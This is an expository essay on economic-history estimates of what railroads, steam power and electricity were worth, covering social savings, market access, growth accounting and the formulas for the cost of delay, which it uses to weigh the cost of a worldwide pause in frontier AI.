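To calculate market access, Donaldson and Hornbeck built a digital map of the railroads, canals, rivers and wagon routes of 1870 and 1890. They then found the cheapest route between every pair of counties, which took about five million calculations. They used Fogel's average rates of 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 cents by water (including his allowances for slow boats and frozen canals) and 23.1 cents by wagon, plus 50 cents a ton for each transfer. At those rates, moving a ton ten miles by wagon cost as much as moving it about 370 miles by rail, so a farm's distance from the nearest station or landing mattered most.

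In Donaldson and Hornbeck's model, every county can make every good, but at different costs, and buyers choose the source that is cheapest with transport included. Workers move until their wages buy the same amount everywhere, and capital goes wherever it earns most. Land cannot move, so the gain from better market access goes to landowners as higher rents. Donaldson and Hornbeck therefore looked for the railroads' effect in the price of farmland.

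The study compared each of 2,327 counties with others in the same state between 1870 and 1890, allowing for gradual differences from north to south and east to west. When a county's market access grew by 1% more than that of others, the value of its farmland grew by about 1.1% more. The model's prediction of 0.93% is within the margin of error.

Railroad companies may have built track where land values were about to rise sharply anyway. But a county's market access also depends on track laid hundreds of miles away, so researchers can test for this. The estimate was similar when Donaldson and Hornbeck left out all trade with counties within 100 miles. It fell to 0.93 when they controlled in detail for the county's own track, and to 0.62 when they also controlled for all track within 40 miles. They attribute part of the drop to errors in measuring market access, which matter more with such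 controls. Even so, the true effect could be well below 1.1, and the loss from removing railroads would then be smaller.

With the 1.1 figure, removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 63.5%. At Fogel's mortgage interest rate of 7.91%, that loss equals 3.40% of GNP a year. The published 2016 version gives 3.2%, as Hornbeck (2025) notes in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*. Donaldson and Hornbeck's 2012 draft of *Railroads and American Economic Growth* gave 6.3%. The estimate fell mainly because they later subtracted the value of buildings and fences from the value of land.

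Fogel's 37 canals would have offset only 13% of the loss. Fogel had expected them to offset about 30% of the loss on trade within regions. Donaldson and Hornbeck got 31% when they followed his approach of measuring each farm's distance from the nearest waterway. The canals would have brought most farmland within 40 miles of water, but farmers in 1890 hauled their crops only about ten miles to a railroad on average, and a few long canals could not replace the dense rail network. Better country roads would have offset about 20% of the loss.

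Donaldson and Hornbeck also tested Holmes and Schmitz's argument that water rates would have been higher without competition from trains. Higher rates would have increased the loss by 22%, from 3.4% to a little over 4% of GNP, so the argument corrects Fogel only slightly.

For farmland, a model with thousands of locations produces roughly the same estimate as Fogel's arithmetic. The model's estimate could hardly have been very large, because all the farmland in the country earned only 5.35% of GNP. The study leaves out gains to manufacturing and any rise in workers' living standards.

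### Factories that were too small

Hornbeck and Rotemberg's *Growth Off the Rails* (2024) extended the approach to manufacturing and got the much larger figure. Their explanation depends on a gap between what an extra unit of output is worth and what it costs to make.

A hypothetical factory makes 1,000 chairs a year and sells them for $1 each. Wood, wages and capital cost 80 cents a chair. If markets worked perfectly, the factory would expand until the last dollar of inputs added just a dollar of output. But an owner with little competition might keep output low to hold the price above cost, a gap economists call a markup. Or the owner might want to expand but be unable to borrow the money for more wood. Either way, the factory doesn't make an additional chair that would be worth $1 and need only 80 cents of inputs.

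Now a railroad arrives. The factory can reach more customers and buy cheaper wood, so it doubles its output to 2,000 chairs. It still uses the same amount of wood and labour for each chair, so its TFP has not changed. But the value of its output now exceeds the cost of its inputs by $400 instead of $200.

Whether the country gains that extra $200 depends on where the additional $800 of inputs came from. If they came from another factory that also turned 80 cents into $1, that factory loses what the chair factory gains. If they came from a mill that needed 90 cents of inputs for each dollar of output, the mill loses $889 of output while the chair factory adds $1,000, and the country gains $111. If they are new to the country, such as immigrant workers and previously uncut timber, it gains the full $200. Most of the disagreement about the size of the railroads' effect is about this last case.

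Hornbeck and Rotemberg use "productivity" to mean total surplus, the value of output minus the cost of inputs, rather than output per unit of input. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute illustrates the difference with an example Hornbeck uses in class. Amy is paid for one minute of work, produces ten units more than she costs, and then stops. Sally works all afternoon at a lower rate and produces 60 units more than she costs. Sally adds more to the economy, even though Amy is more productive per minute.

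### The evidence from manufacturing

Hornbeck and Rotemberg digitized census tables for 1860, 1870 and 1880 that list the revenue and costs of each industry in each county. Across 1,802 counties, spending on materials, labour and capital averaged about 80% of revenue. They treat the remaining 20% as a sign that most counties produced too little.

They then compared counties by how much their market access grew. A county whose market access grew by one standard deviation more (24%) had 19% more revenue by 1880 and spent 16% to 20% more on each type of input. Its surplus was about 20% larger. Output per unit of input accounted for less than four percentage points of that, too little to distinguish from zero. Counties mostly gained more factories of about the same size, and the gap between the value and cost of inputs did not shrink. The railroads seem to have expanded an inefficient economy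 without making it more efficient.

To check that railroads were not simply following growth, they used an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Their instrument was each county's access to markets by water in 1860. Counties on good waterways had less to gain from trains, so their market access grew more slowly for a reason unrelated to where companies chose to lay track. This method gives a 22% increase in surplus, close to the original 20%, but the plausible range runs from 3% to 44%. The check is valid only if counties near water would otherwise have grown like the rest. In a separate test, allowing for all track within 40 miles reduced the effect to 14%.

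Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that losing the railroads would have reduced the national annual surplus in 1890 by $3.2 billion, or 26.7% of GDP. Their 2019 working paper had put the loss at 25%. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, reported the 25% as a fall in GDP, but it is the lost surplus as a share of GDP. Total GDP would fall by far more than a quarter, because Hornbeck and Rotemberg's main scenario removes two-thirds of the population.

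Most of the result comes from multiplying three numbers. Averaged over the whole economy, inputs were worth about 13 cents more than they cost for each dollar of sales. Total sales were 1.6 times GDP, because materials are sold more than once before reaching the final buyer. The use of inputs would have fallen by 1.11 in logarithms, or about two-thirds. Multiplying 0.132 by 1.6 by 1.11 gives a fall of 0.234 in logarithms, or 21%. The remaining six percentage points come from inputs moving toward counties where they added less.

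### What the railroads' owners received

Building the railroads had cost about $8.1 billion, including land and equipment. Their owners and lenders earned $285 million in 1890, a return of 3.5%. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add $414 million for the higher value of farmland and $3,204 million for the larger surplus elsewhere. The total is 48% of the cost, and the owners and lenders received 7% of that total. In the working paper, these figures were 43% and 8%.

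The railroads' profits therefore made up less than a tenth of their value, so what investors earn from AI could also greatly understate its value. But the social return and the railroads' share of it both depend heavily on the 26.7% estimate. Without the gains from inefficient markets, the same calculation gives a social return of 8.6%, and the railroads' share rises to 41%.

### How a social saving can be too low

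Fogel's upper bound assumes that people cut back on shipping only when that costs less than carrying on. This fails when a private decision to cut back has costs for other people. Suppose the chair factory's owner barely profits from his last 100 chairs, because he has to lower the price of all the others to sell them. When freight rises by five cents a chair, he stops making them. The social saving on those chairs is $5, the extra cost of shipping them anyway. But buyers valued them at $100 and the inputs were worth $80 elsewhere, so the country loses $20, four times the extra shipping cost.

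A higher elasticity of demand now has two opposite effects. It still pulls the true loss below the social saving, but when markets are inefficient, it also makes more worthwhile production disappear. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the gaps. In 2025 lecture slides, Hornbeck concludes that social savings "are not a meaningful upper bound". That is logically correct wherever markups or scarce credit hold production back, though Fogel's figure could still be close to the true loss if the gaps were small.

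Fogel's answer to Paul David does not work against this objection, because Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume no economies of scale at all.

### How much depends on the measured gaps

The estimated loss of surplus would be zero if there were no gaps between the value and cost of inputs. Nobody observes these gaps directly, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer them from revenue not accounted for by spending on inputs. Any cost that the census missed therefore looks like a market failure. For example, the gaps would look too big if owners underreported their own labour or factories rented machines. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also assume that doubling every input exactly doubles output. If output less than doubled, part of the apparent gap would disappear.

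They had no comparable data for farms, so they assumed that farming was as inefficient as manufacturing in the same county. Assuming instead that farming was fully efficient lowers the estimated loss from 26.7% to 16.5%. Other ways of measuring the gaps for labour and capital give losses of 20% to 24%. The result also depends on the average value of a shipped ton, because a given freight charge matters less for expensive goods. At $20 a ton the loss is 36%, and at $50 it is 23%. The published 99% confidence interval, 24.7% to 26.9%, covers only random variation in the measured gaps, so it greatly understates the real uncertainty.

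The measured gaps aren't unusually large, however. Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the gap in American manufacturing at 0.15 in 1880 and about 0.3 in 1997. Critics who dismiss the 1880 gap as an accounting error would have to explain why better modern data show a larger one.

### Could the people have gone elsewhere?

The assumption about population matters even more. The 26.7% estimate depends on the assumption that American workers would have been just as well off without railroads, because people would have left, or never come, until wages recovered. This would have required the 1890 population to be 66% lower. The population in 1840 was 73% lower than in 1890, so the scenario removes about half a century of growth. The model also attributes 84% of population growth between 1860 and 1890 to railroad expansion, which leaves little to be explained by other causes, such as hardship in Europe or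 cheaper steamship tickets.

The opposite assumption is that everyone stays. The table shows both for several versions of the 1890 transport network.

| Transport network in 1890 | Loss of surplus if people leave, % of GDP | Loss of surplus if everyone stays, % of GDP | Fall in real wages if everyone stays, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No railroads | 26.7 | 5.5 | 32.7 |
| No railroads, but Fogel's canals | 23.5 | 4.4 | 29.0 |
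| Only the railroads of 1860 | 15.6 | 4.1 | 18.3 |
| Only the railroads of 1870 | 9.9 | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| Only the railroads of 1880 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| All railroads, at twice the price | 8.7 | 1.4 | 11.1 |

The true effect is probably in between. If the country had lacked only its immigrants and their American-born children, its population would have been 33% lower, and the surplus would have fallen by 14% of GDP and real wages by 22%. If people had responded to the loss of the railroads as strongly as American workers responded to local changes within a decade, the population would have been 51% lower, and the surplus would have fallen by 20% and wages by 13%.

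These figures leave out the direct cost of more expensive transport. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add Fogel's 2.7% to the 5.5%, for a total of about 8%, or three times his estimate. In the scenario where people leave, they instead add the loss of land value, which they estimate at 3.5%, for a total of about 30%. The same data and model thus produce a total of either 8% or 30%, depending on whether people could have gone elsewhere.

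If everyone stays, the total is lower, but real wages still fall by almost a third, because people crowd onto the land near water and pay more for goods. Assuming that farming was efficient barely changes this fall, so it comes mostly from the model of trade and not from the gaps. Real wages differ from national income, which also includes the earnings of landowners and other owners. But a study of welfare could not ignore the fall in wages, which is much larger than anything in Fogel's work.

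The higher total is a loss to the United States rather than to the world, because it does not subtract what people who never crossed the Atlantic would have produced in Europe. The case in which everyone stays is probably the better comparison for a worldwide pause in AI, since no workers could arrive from outside or leave.

The rows with partial networks are more like a delay than having no railroads at all. If construction had stopped in 1880, the loss in 1890 would have been 2.6% of GDP, about a tenth of the loss from having no railroads. Stopping in 1870 would have caused a loss nearly four times as large as stopping in 1880.

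### From counties to a country

Comparing counties cannot by itself give a national total. If a railroad moves a factory from one county to another, the first county loses and the second gains, and this looks the same as real growth in a regression that measures the difference between them. Baum-Snow et al. (2016), who studied the effects of highways, note that national estimates require "strong structural assumptions", though they consider models that rely on such assumptions indispensable.

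Hornbeck and Rotemberg tested their model by changing only the railroad network and measuring how the simulated counties responded. One standard deviation more growth in market access raised the surplus by 19.7%, almost the same as the 20.4% in the real data, although they had not fitted the model to that number. The match is partly luck, because two errors roughly cancel out. Spending on inputs responds too strongly in the model, by 26% instead of 16% to 20%, while output per unit of input does not respond at all. The test also covers only differences between counties, so it cannot confirm the assumption that most affects the total, which is how many people would have left the country.

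Some omissions make the estimate too low. Hornbeck and Rotemberg hold technology fixed, so their estimate excludes the loss of inventions or management methods that larger markets may have encouraged. They also count only the benefits of freight, not those of passenger travel.

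## Steam and electric power: growth accounting and factory records

The American railroad studies mostly describe 1890, when trains were already cheap and reached most of the country. Steam engines and electric motors needed decades of improvement before they were that useful. Historians have followed both technologies through those decades and estimated when the benefits came as well as how large they were. The timing matters for the cost of a delay because a delay changes when the benefits arrive.

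### Steam power in 1800

In 1978 the economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated the social saving from British steam power in 1800. Railways and steamships did not exist yet, so he was valuing stationary engines, which pumped water out of mines and drove machinery in mills. He estimated that replacing all of them, mainly with water power, would have cost about 0.2% of GDP. The loss would have been about half as large, as Leunig reports, if users had lacked only the improved engine that James Watt patented in 1769, because they would still have had the older "atmospheric" engines.

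These numbers are small for the machine people most associate with the Industrial Revolution, mainly because Britain had so few steam engines. In 1800 they supplied about 35,000 horsepower, only 12,000 of it from Watt's engines, while waterwheels supplied 120,000. Water was also cheaper for most users, so even a mill using steam might have lost little by switching to water.

| Britain | 1760 | 1800 | 1830 | 1870 | 1907–10 |
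|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam horsepower | 5,000 | 35,000 | 165,000 | 2,060,000 | 9,659,000 |
| Water horsepower | 70,000 | 120,000 | 165,000 | 230,000 | 178,000 |
| Yearly cost of one steam horsepower, £ | 33.5 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The figures come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004). The costs are for a textile mill near cheap coal, except in 1760, when the typical engine pumped water out of a mine.

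By 1870 steam supplied nine times as much power as water. Britain could not have replaced all of it with waterwheels, and wind and animals cost considerably more. Measured against the same comparator, the social saving for 1870 would therefore be much larger than 0.2% of GDP. Leunig cites Dan Bogart's estimate that turnpikes (toll roads run by local trusts) saved at least 1.65% of national income in 1815, eight times von Tunzelmann's figure for steam. But turnpikes already ran through more than half of English parishes, while steam had barely begun to spread, so the comparison is weak evidence of which invention mattered more in the end.

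### Eighty years of better engines

Early steam engines burned too much coal. The engines before Watt's used about 30 pounds per horsepower-hour, and Watt's used 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth, but they needed much stronger boilers.

Cornish tin mines adopted high-pressure steam early because coal was very expensive there. By the early 1830s, Cornish engineers' improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal and mainly needed reliable engines, so high pressure did not pay there until after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. A horsepower in a Lancashire mill cost the same in 1830 as in 1800.

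Steamships took even longer, because every ton of coal on board took the place of a ton of cargo. A steamship crossed the Atlantic in 1838, but in 1870 the longest commercially viable voyage was still about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, more efficient engines and cheap, high-quality steel for lighter hulls had made voyages from Britain to the Far East and California viable.

### How growth accounting works

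Growth accounting means dividing measured growth among labour, capital and productivity, or among technologies. For a single technology, economists add two terms:

contribution to growth = (its capital's share of national income × growth of that capital per worker) + (its output as a share of GDP × growth of its TFP)

The first term, capital deepening, covers the extra output from giving each worker more of the equipment. The second covers improvements that let the technology deliver the same service with fewer inputs.

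Between 1850 and 1870, for example, British railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year. Railway profits were 2.1% of GDP, so this capital deepening added 0.12 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Railway TFP grew by 3.5% a year and railway revenue was 4% of GDP, so TFP growth added another 0.14 points, for a total of 0.26.

Crafts did this calculation for stationary engines, railways and steamships. The last column of the table adds up the TFP terms alone.

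| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam | TFP only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

(Percentage points a year of growth in British output per worker.)

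Steam added about 1% to output per worker in the 70 years before 1830 and about 25% in the 80 years after. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. This timing fits the revised national accounts in *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (Crafts 2023), in which productivity growth across the whole economy also peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Most of steam's peak contribution came from railways, a use its pioneers had not foreseen.

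The early figures are low partly because any new technology starts with a small weight in the economy, however fast it improves. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, give steam engines a weight of 1.7% of GDP in 1830. Even if every engine had become 10% more productive in a single year, the economy would have gained only 0.17%.

Some of the inputs are rough. For example, Crafts used horsepower to measure the growth of steam capital. He also assumed that Lancashire's engines made no progress from 1800 to 1830, because the cost data, taken literally, would mean they got worse. But the contributions before 1830 are so small that even tripling them would not change the pattern.

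### Why growth accounting gives the largest figure

The TFP term is closely related to the social saving. If wages, interest and the price of coal stay the same, a technology that gets twice as much from its inputs can provide its service at half the price. Crafts (2010), in *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth*, uses this to show that

social saving ÷ GDP = percentage rise in the industry's TFP × (industry's revenue ÷ GDP)

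Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of a steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices, so a pound bought about 98% more steam power. Multiplying the £3.9 fall by the 9.66 million horsepower Britain had in 1910 gives a social saving of £37.7 million, or about 1.8% of GDP. Growth accounting gives the same amount by multiplying the 98% gain by the share of GDP spent on steam power, which was 1.9% at the 1910 cost. Spread over 40 years, the saving equals the 0.05 percentage points a year that TFP in stationary steam engines contributed to growth.

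The 1.8% is what Britain would have lost in 1910 if its steam engines had stopped improving in 1870. This resembles an AI pause that leaves existing models in use. The figure does not measure what Britain would have lost without any steam power, using sources such as waterwheels instead.

Growth accounting then adds the capital deepening. Suppose a mill owner spends £1,000 on an engine. It earns him £50 a year, the normal return on such a sum, and saves his customers £20 a year on cloth. In growth accounting, the engine's contribution is the full £70. But without steam engines, he could have spent the £1,000 on a warehouse and earned the same £50, so the country would have lost only £20. The loss would be the full £70 only if the money, and the labour and iron it paid for, would otherwise have stood idle.

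Leunig concludes that a growth accounting estimate always exceeds the social saving, that the social saving equals the TFP term, and that it exceeds the consumer surplus whenever buyers respond to price. This ranking assumes that markets work well, and it can fail when the value of inputs differs from their cost, as in Hornbeck and Rotemberg. *The Growth Contribution of Colonial Indian Railways in Comparative Perspective* (Bogart, Chaudhary and Herranz-Loncán, 2023) uses growth accounting to estimate that railways had raised Indian GDP per head by 13.8% by 1912, so this figure is not comparable with the social savings of other countries.

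The difference is large for steam. From 1760 to 1910, Crafts's yearly figures add up to about 26% of output per worker with capital deepening and about 12% without it. Between 1830 and 1850, when Britain was laying railway track very quickly, leaving out capital deepening reduces steam's contribution by four-fifths.

Fogel left capital out because he assumed that investors would have earned the same return elsewhere. This may understate the loss from not having railways. By 1855 British railway capital equalled 30% of a year's GDP, and returns would probably have fallen if savers had put that much more into canals and warehouses. Crafts says that finding the true loss would require a complex model of how other investment would have changed. He presents his own figures as a record of how much steam contributed, not as an estimate of how much slower Britain would have grown without it.

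### Benefits that the accounts miss

Growth accounting does not give a reliable upper bound either, because it can miss spillovers, which are gains in other industries that the technology's makers aren't paid for. The Corliss engine, a steam engine with better valves and a steadier flow of power, may have had large spillovers. In *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg point out that water power was cheap but tied factories to places with suitable rivers. They argue that the Corliss engine helped American industry move to cities, where firms could benefit from being close to one another.

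Spillovers before 1850 were probably small. Von Tunzelmann noted that inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. An earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001), estimated an upper limit by attributing to steam all the productivity growth in the cotton, wool and iron industries between 1780 and 1860. This would add 0.22 percentage points a year, far more than steam's measured contribution before 1830 but still modest. The Corliss engine did not reach Britain until 1861, so counting its spillovers would increase steam's total contribution and shift more of it to later years.

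What a country produces also differs from what it gains. Britain exported much of its cotton cloth, so foreign customers benefited when cheaper production lowered prices. Knick Harley estimated that the growth of the cotton industry during the Industrial Revolution was worth a little over 11% of British income in 1841. Without an adjustment for falling export prices, the figure would have been 25%. A British official weighing a delay might care only about the 11%, but the cost of a worldwide delay also includes the loss to foreign customers.

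### Factories built around a shaft

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David offered a historical explanation in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). He argued that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, so their order often did not match the order of the work. Factories had several floors to keep the machines near the engine, and the buildings had to be strong enough to hold the heavy shafts. Even to run one machine, the engine had to turn the shafting that led to it.

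The first factories to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, many used smaller motors that each drove a group of machines. These changes saved some power but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and made the belts and shafts unnecessary. According to the historian Warren Devine, whose work Crafts and Woltjer summarise, owners could arrange machines more flexibly, move materials more easily, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could produce the same output with less capital.

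All of this took about 40 years. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and their share did not pass one half until about 1920. TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929.

David gave several reasons for the wait. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only in the second half of the 1910s. Engineers and architects had to learn how to design an electric factory. The owner of a sound mill with a working steam engine had little reason to tear it down, so the first to benefit were mostly new and growing industries that were building plants anyway.

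### How much of the 1920s was electricity?

Productivity could have boomed during electrification without one causing the other, so Paul David and Gavin Wright compared industries. Those that adopted unit drive more extensively in the 1920s had a larger acceleration in TFP growth. From this, they estimated that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth, half of the total acceleration.

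The comparison makes the explanation more plausible, but it could overstate electricity's role. An industry that was rebuilding its plants for another reason, such as to install assembly lines, would have bought new motors at the same time. But unit drive may have made some of those assembly lines practical, in which case electricity deserves part of the credit, though a correlation across industries doesn't show how much.

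Electricity's estimated contribution to the whole economy depends largely on how economists treat these spillovers. Crafts and Woltjer give the following figures, with computers, software and telecommunications equipment for comparison.

| Technology (United States) | Period | Contribution to growth of output per worker, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| Electricity, without spillovers | 1919–29 | 0.14 |
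| Electricity, with spillovers | 1919–29 | 0.37 |
| Electricity | 1929–41 | 0.20 |
| Computers and communications | 1974–95 | 0.77 |
| Computers and communications | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| Computers and communications | 2004–12 | 0.64 |

In his 2001 paper, Crafts put electricity's contribution in the 1920s at 0.98 percentage points a year, of which 0.7 came from spillovers. Where he could, he chose assumptions that would make this estimate an upper bound, and he counted the capital of both power companies and their customers. Estimates for the decade from Crafts's work thus range from 0.14 to 0.98 points a year, a factor of seven.

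Even 0.37 is only about a sixth of the 2.37% annual growth in American output per hour in the 1920s. But the estimates leave out benefits that may matter a good deal for welfare. Electric light made evenings more useful and homes safer from fire, and factory TFP includes neither benefit.

### Places that got power first

Another way to study electrification is to compare places that got electricity at different times. Martin Fiszbein and three co-authors did this for American manufacturing in a 2020 working paper. Geography, particularly the potential for hydroelectric power, made electricity cheaper in some places, so they could estimate its effects without relying only on which factories chose to buy it. They found that electrification raised output per worker, while its effects on employment varied.

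*Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini, 2020) compares rural counties that the growing American power grid reached earlier or later between 1930 and 1960. In the short run, electricity increased farm employment, the farm population and rural property values, but had little effect on other local businesses. Counties that got power early also kept growing faster for decades after the whole country had it. In remote areas this growth came from farming, while near large cities electricity encouraged suburbs to spread.

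The late counties eventually received electricity but remained behind the early ones, so the losses from the delay continued after they were connected.

As in the railroad studies, however, part of the gap between early and late counties is a transfer from one place to another, which makes the national cost of delay look too high. Comparing counties also creates a bias in the other direction, because early and late counties could buy from the same manufacturers. A county connected in 1950 could buy pumps, refrigerators and milking machines that manufacturers had spent 20 years improving for customers elsewhere. If the whole country had waited until 1950, those customers would not have existed, and the equipment would have been more primitive.

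This second problem is especially serious for frontier AI. A company or country that adopts late can copy what others have learned, but in a worldwide pause there is nobody ahead to copy.

### If the engine had come ten years later

Steam and electricity support two very different conclusions about delay. The first is that delaying a new technology costs little, because hardly anyone uses it at first. Watt's engine was worth only 0.1% of British GDP in 1800, three decades after he patented it. If the engine had arrived ten years late but every later development had still happened when it did, Britain would have lost less than 0.1% of GDP in each of ten years.

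But if everything that followed had also happened ten years later, Britain in 1870 would have had the steam power of 1860. With steam adding 0.41 percentage points a year, output per worker would have been about 4% lower, or 2% lower if only the TFP term is counted. The loss in that one year would have been at least twenty times the yearly loss from the first kind of delay, and the years around it would have had losses too.

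Which of these is closer to the truth depends on why the benefits took so long. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* summarises the reasons Crafts gave in a 2021 study: the technology improves in small steps, its equipment gets cheaper gradually, and firms need time to reorganise. Some of this progress can begin only once people have the technology, so delaying the technology delays that progress too. For example, Cornish engineers improved high-pressure engines by building and running them, and factory designers could not learn how to use small motors until those motors existed.

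Other causes of the wait don't depend on when the invention arrives. Steamships needed cheap steel, and steelmakers would probably have developed it at about the same time even if Watt had been ten years late. A mill built in 1885 might have been due for replacement in 1925 whether electric motors became available in 1890 or 1900. With the later date, its owner would have lost some years of using an electric motor to drive the old shafts, which brought little benefit, but could still have built a modern factory in 1925. In cases like these, much of the initial delay disappears.

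The cost of delay for steam or electricity was therefore probably between the two extremes, but growth accounting cannot show where, because it measures when the gains came and not what they depended on.

Discounting also matters when the lag is long. At 3% a year, a loss 40 years in the future counts for 31% as much as the same loss today, and a loss 80 years in the future counts for 9%. A planner in 1769 who discounted at that rate would have given little weight to the steam power of 1850, even if the delay had postponed it by the same number of years.

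The lags have shortened, however. Steam took about 80 years to have its main effect and electricity about 40. Microchips appeared in 1959, and by 1974–95 computers and communications were contributing almost twice as much each year as steam did at its peak. By 2006, Crafts estimates, they had raised output per worker by about as much as steam had in 150 years. He suggests that societies may be getting better at using new technologies, with more education, better science and more support for research. The cost of computing fell by about half every year between 1950 and 2005, while the cost of steam power took 150 years to fall by seven-eighths. If a technology improves and spreads that quickly, the early period in which a delay loses little output is short.

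People at the time also could not have told from the early figures how much was at stake. A careful economist in 1800 would have found that steam was worth 0.2% of GDP, and one in 1899 would have found that electric motors drove less than a twentieth of factory machinery. Both would have been right about the present and could reasonably have concluded that a few years' delay hardly mattered.

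## From absence to delay: the arithmetic and three delayed technologies

Most of the historical estimates are of what a country would lose if it never got a technology, whereas a pause would delay frontier AI. Converting the loss from absence into the loss from delay takes a short formula and an assumption about how fully the economy recovers after the delay. Changing that assumption can change the answer by a factor of ten.

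### What a year's delay costs

Let V be the value today of all the benefits a technology will ever bring, with later benefits discounted. Now suppose that the whole stream of benefits arrives T years late, so that a benefit worth 1% of GDP comes in 1891 instead of 1890. Discounting makes it less valuable, because people wait longer for it. But the economy has grown in the meantime, so 1% of GDP is more money than it was. What matters is the difference between the two rates, d, which is the discount rate minus the growth rate of the economy. The late stream is worth V × e^(−dT), where e is about 2.718, so

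cost of delay = V(1 − e^(−dT))

If the discount rate is 4% and the economy grows by 2% a year, d is 2%. A one-year delay then costs about 2% of V, a ten-year delay 18%, and a 35-year delay half.

Suppose railroads had been worth 4.7% of GDP, Fogel's figure for 1890, every year from the start. Never having them would cost 4.7% ÷ 0.02, or 235% of a year's GDP. Getting them a year late would cost about 4.7% of one year's GDP, because the country would go without railroads for that year and then be exactly where it would have been.

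A delay might instead leave output permanently 1% lower, a loss worth 1% ÷ 0.02, or 50% of a year's GDP. If the gap closes at 20% a year, halving in three and a half years, the loss is 1% ÷ (0.02 + 0.20), or about 4.5% of a year's GDP.

| Effect of a one-year delay | Cost if d = 1% | Cost if d = 2% | Cost if d = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% of GDP lost for one year, then full recovery | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
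| Output 1% lower for ever | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Output 1% lower at first, with the gap closing at 20% a year | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

(Percent of one year's GDP.)

A year without any of Fogel's railroads costs less than a tenth as much as a permanent gap of 1%. A one-year delay with full recovery would cost as much as the permanent gap only if the technology were worth half of GDP from its first day. So recovery after the delay matters more than the size of the technology. It also determines how much the discount rate matters. Raising d from 1% to 4% cuts the cost of a permanent gap by three-quarters and hardly affects the other two cases.

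### When does the gap close?

A delay can leave a permanent gap if the technology keeps improving. If its benefits grow by 1% of GDP every year without end, a country that starts a year late stays a year behind, and its output is always 1% lower than it would have been. That permanent loss is equivalent to losing half a year's GDP. The formula gives the same answer, since the whole stream of benefits is worth 25 years' GDP and 2% of that is half a year's GDP.

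But suppose the benefits stop growing after ten years, because everyone who can use the technology already does. The late country then catches up in the eleventh year without speeding up, and the delay costs about 9% of a year's GDP instead of 50%. An estimate of a delay's cost therefore depends on how long the benefits would keep growing, which nobody knows at the start.

The late country may also catch up by moving faster, because other industries keep advancing during the delay. Steelmakers did so while steamship builders waited for better hulls, and the computing power that chipmakers add during an AI pause would be available when it ended. But the country may fail to catch up if the delay breaks up the teams that knew how to do the work or postpones a discovery on which several others depend.

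### A trillion dollars for a tenth of a point

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), the economist Matt Clancy estimated how much it would be worth if American GDP per person grew by 2.1% instead of the usual 2% for a single year, and then went back to growing at 2%.

GDP per person is about $90,000, so the extra tenth of a percentage point is worth $90 per person, or $30.6 billion for 340 million Americans. Later progress builds on this slightly higher base, so the gain recurs every year. The average American is about 40 and has about 25 years left to work. Clancy multiplied $30.6 billion by 25 and got $765 billion.

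The second part is health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades, and Clancy attributes most of that to medical progress. Growth of 2.1% is 5% faster than growth of 2%, so he made the year's rise in life expectancy 5% larger too. That adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to each life. The US Department of Health and Human Services values a year of life at $282,000 to $1.5 million. At the lowest value, the extra days are worth $1,410 a person, or $479 billion for the country.

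The two parts add up to about $1.2 trillion, or roughly $3,700 for each American. This simple version leaves out discounting, population change and people not yet born. Clancy's fuller model includes these and, with his default settings, also gives $1.2 trillion. A public version of the calculator, Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), simulates the economy for 300 years with and without the boost. It then calculates how much cash, paid out today, would make people as well off without the boost as they would be with it.

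Clancy assumes the gain is permanent, as in the second row of the table above. If the extra 0.1% of income faded at 20% a year, his $765 billion would fall to about $150 billion. Assuming permanence is reasonable for a boost to all technology, since researchers everywhere would start from a more advanced base. It is harder to justify for a pause in one field, where companies would be eager to catch up.

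The AI policy writer Séb Krier (2026) used the estimate to argue against pausing AI. When he hears talk of a pause, he thinks of the cumulative value people would lose, the poverty that would persist and the deaths from delayed medical advances. He thinks some version of a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but only if the evidence for it were very strong.

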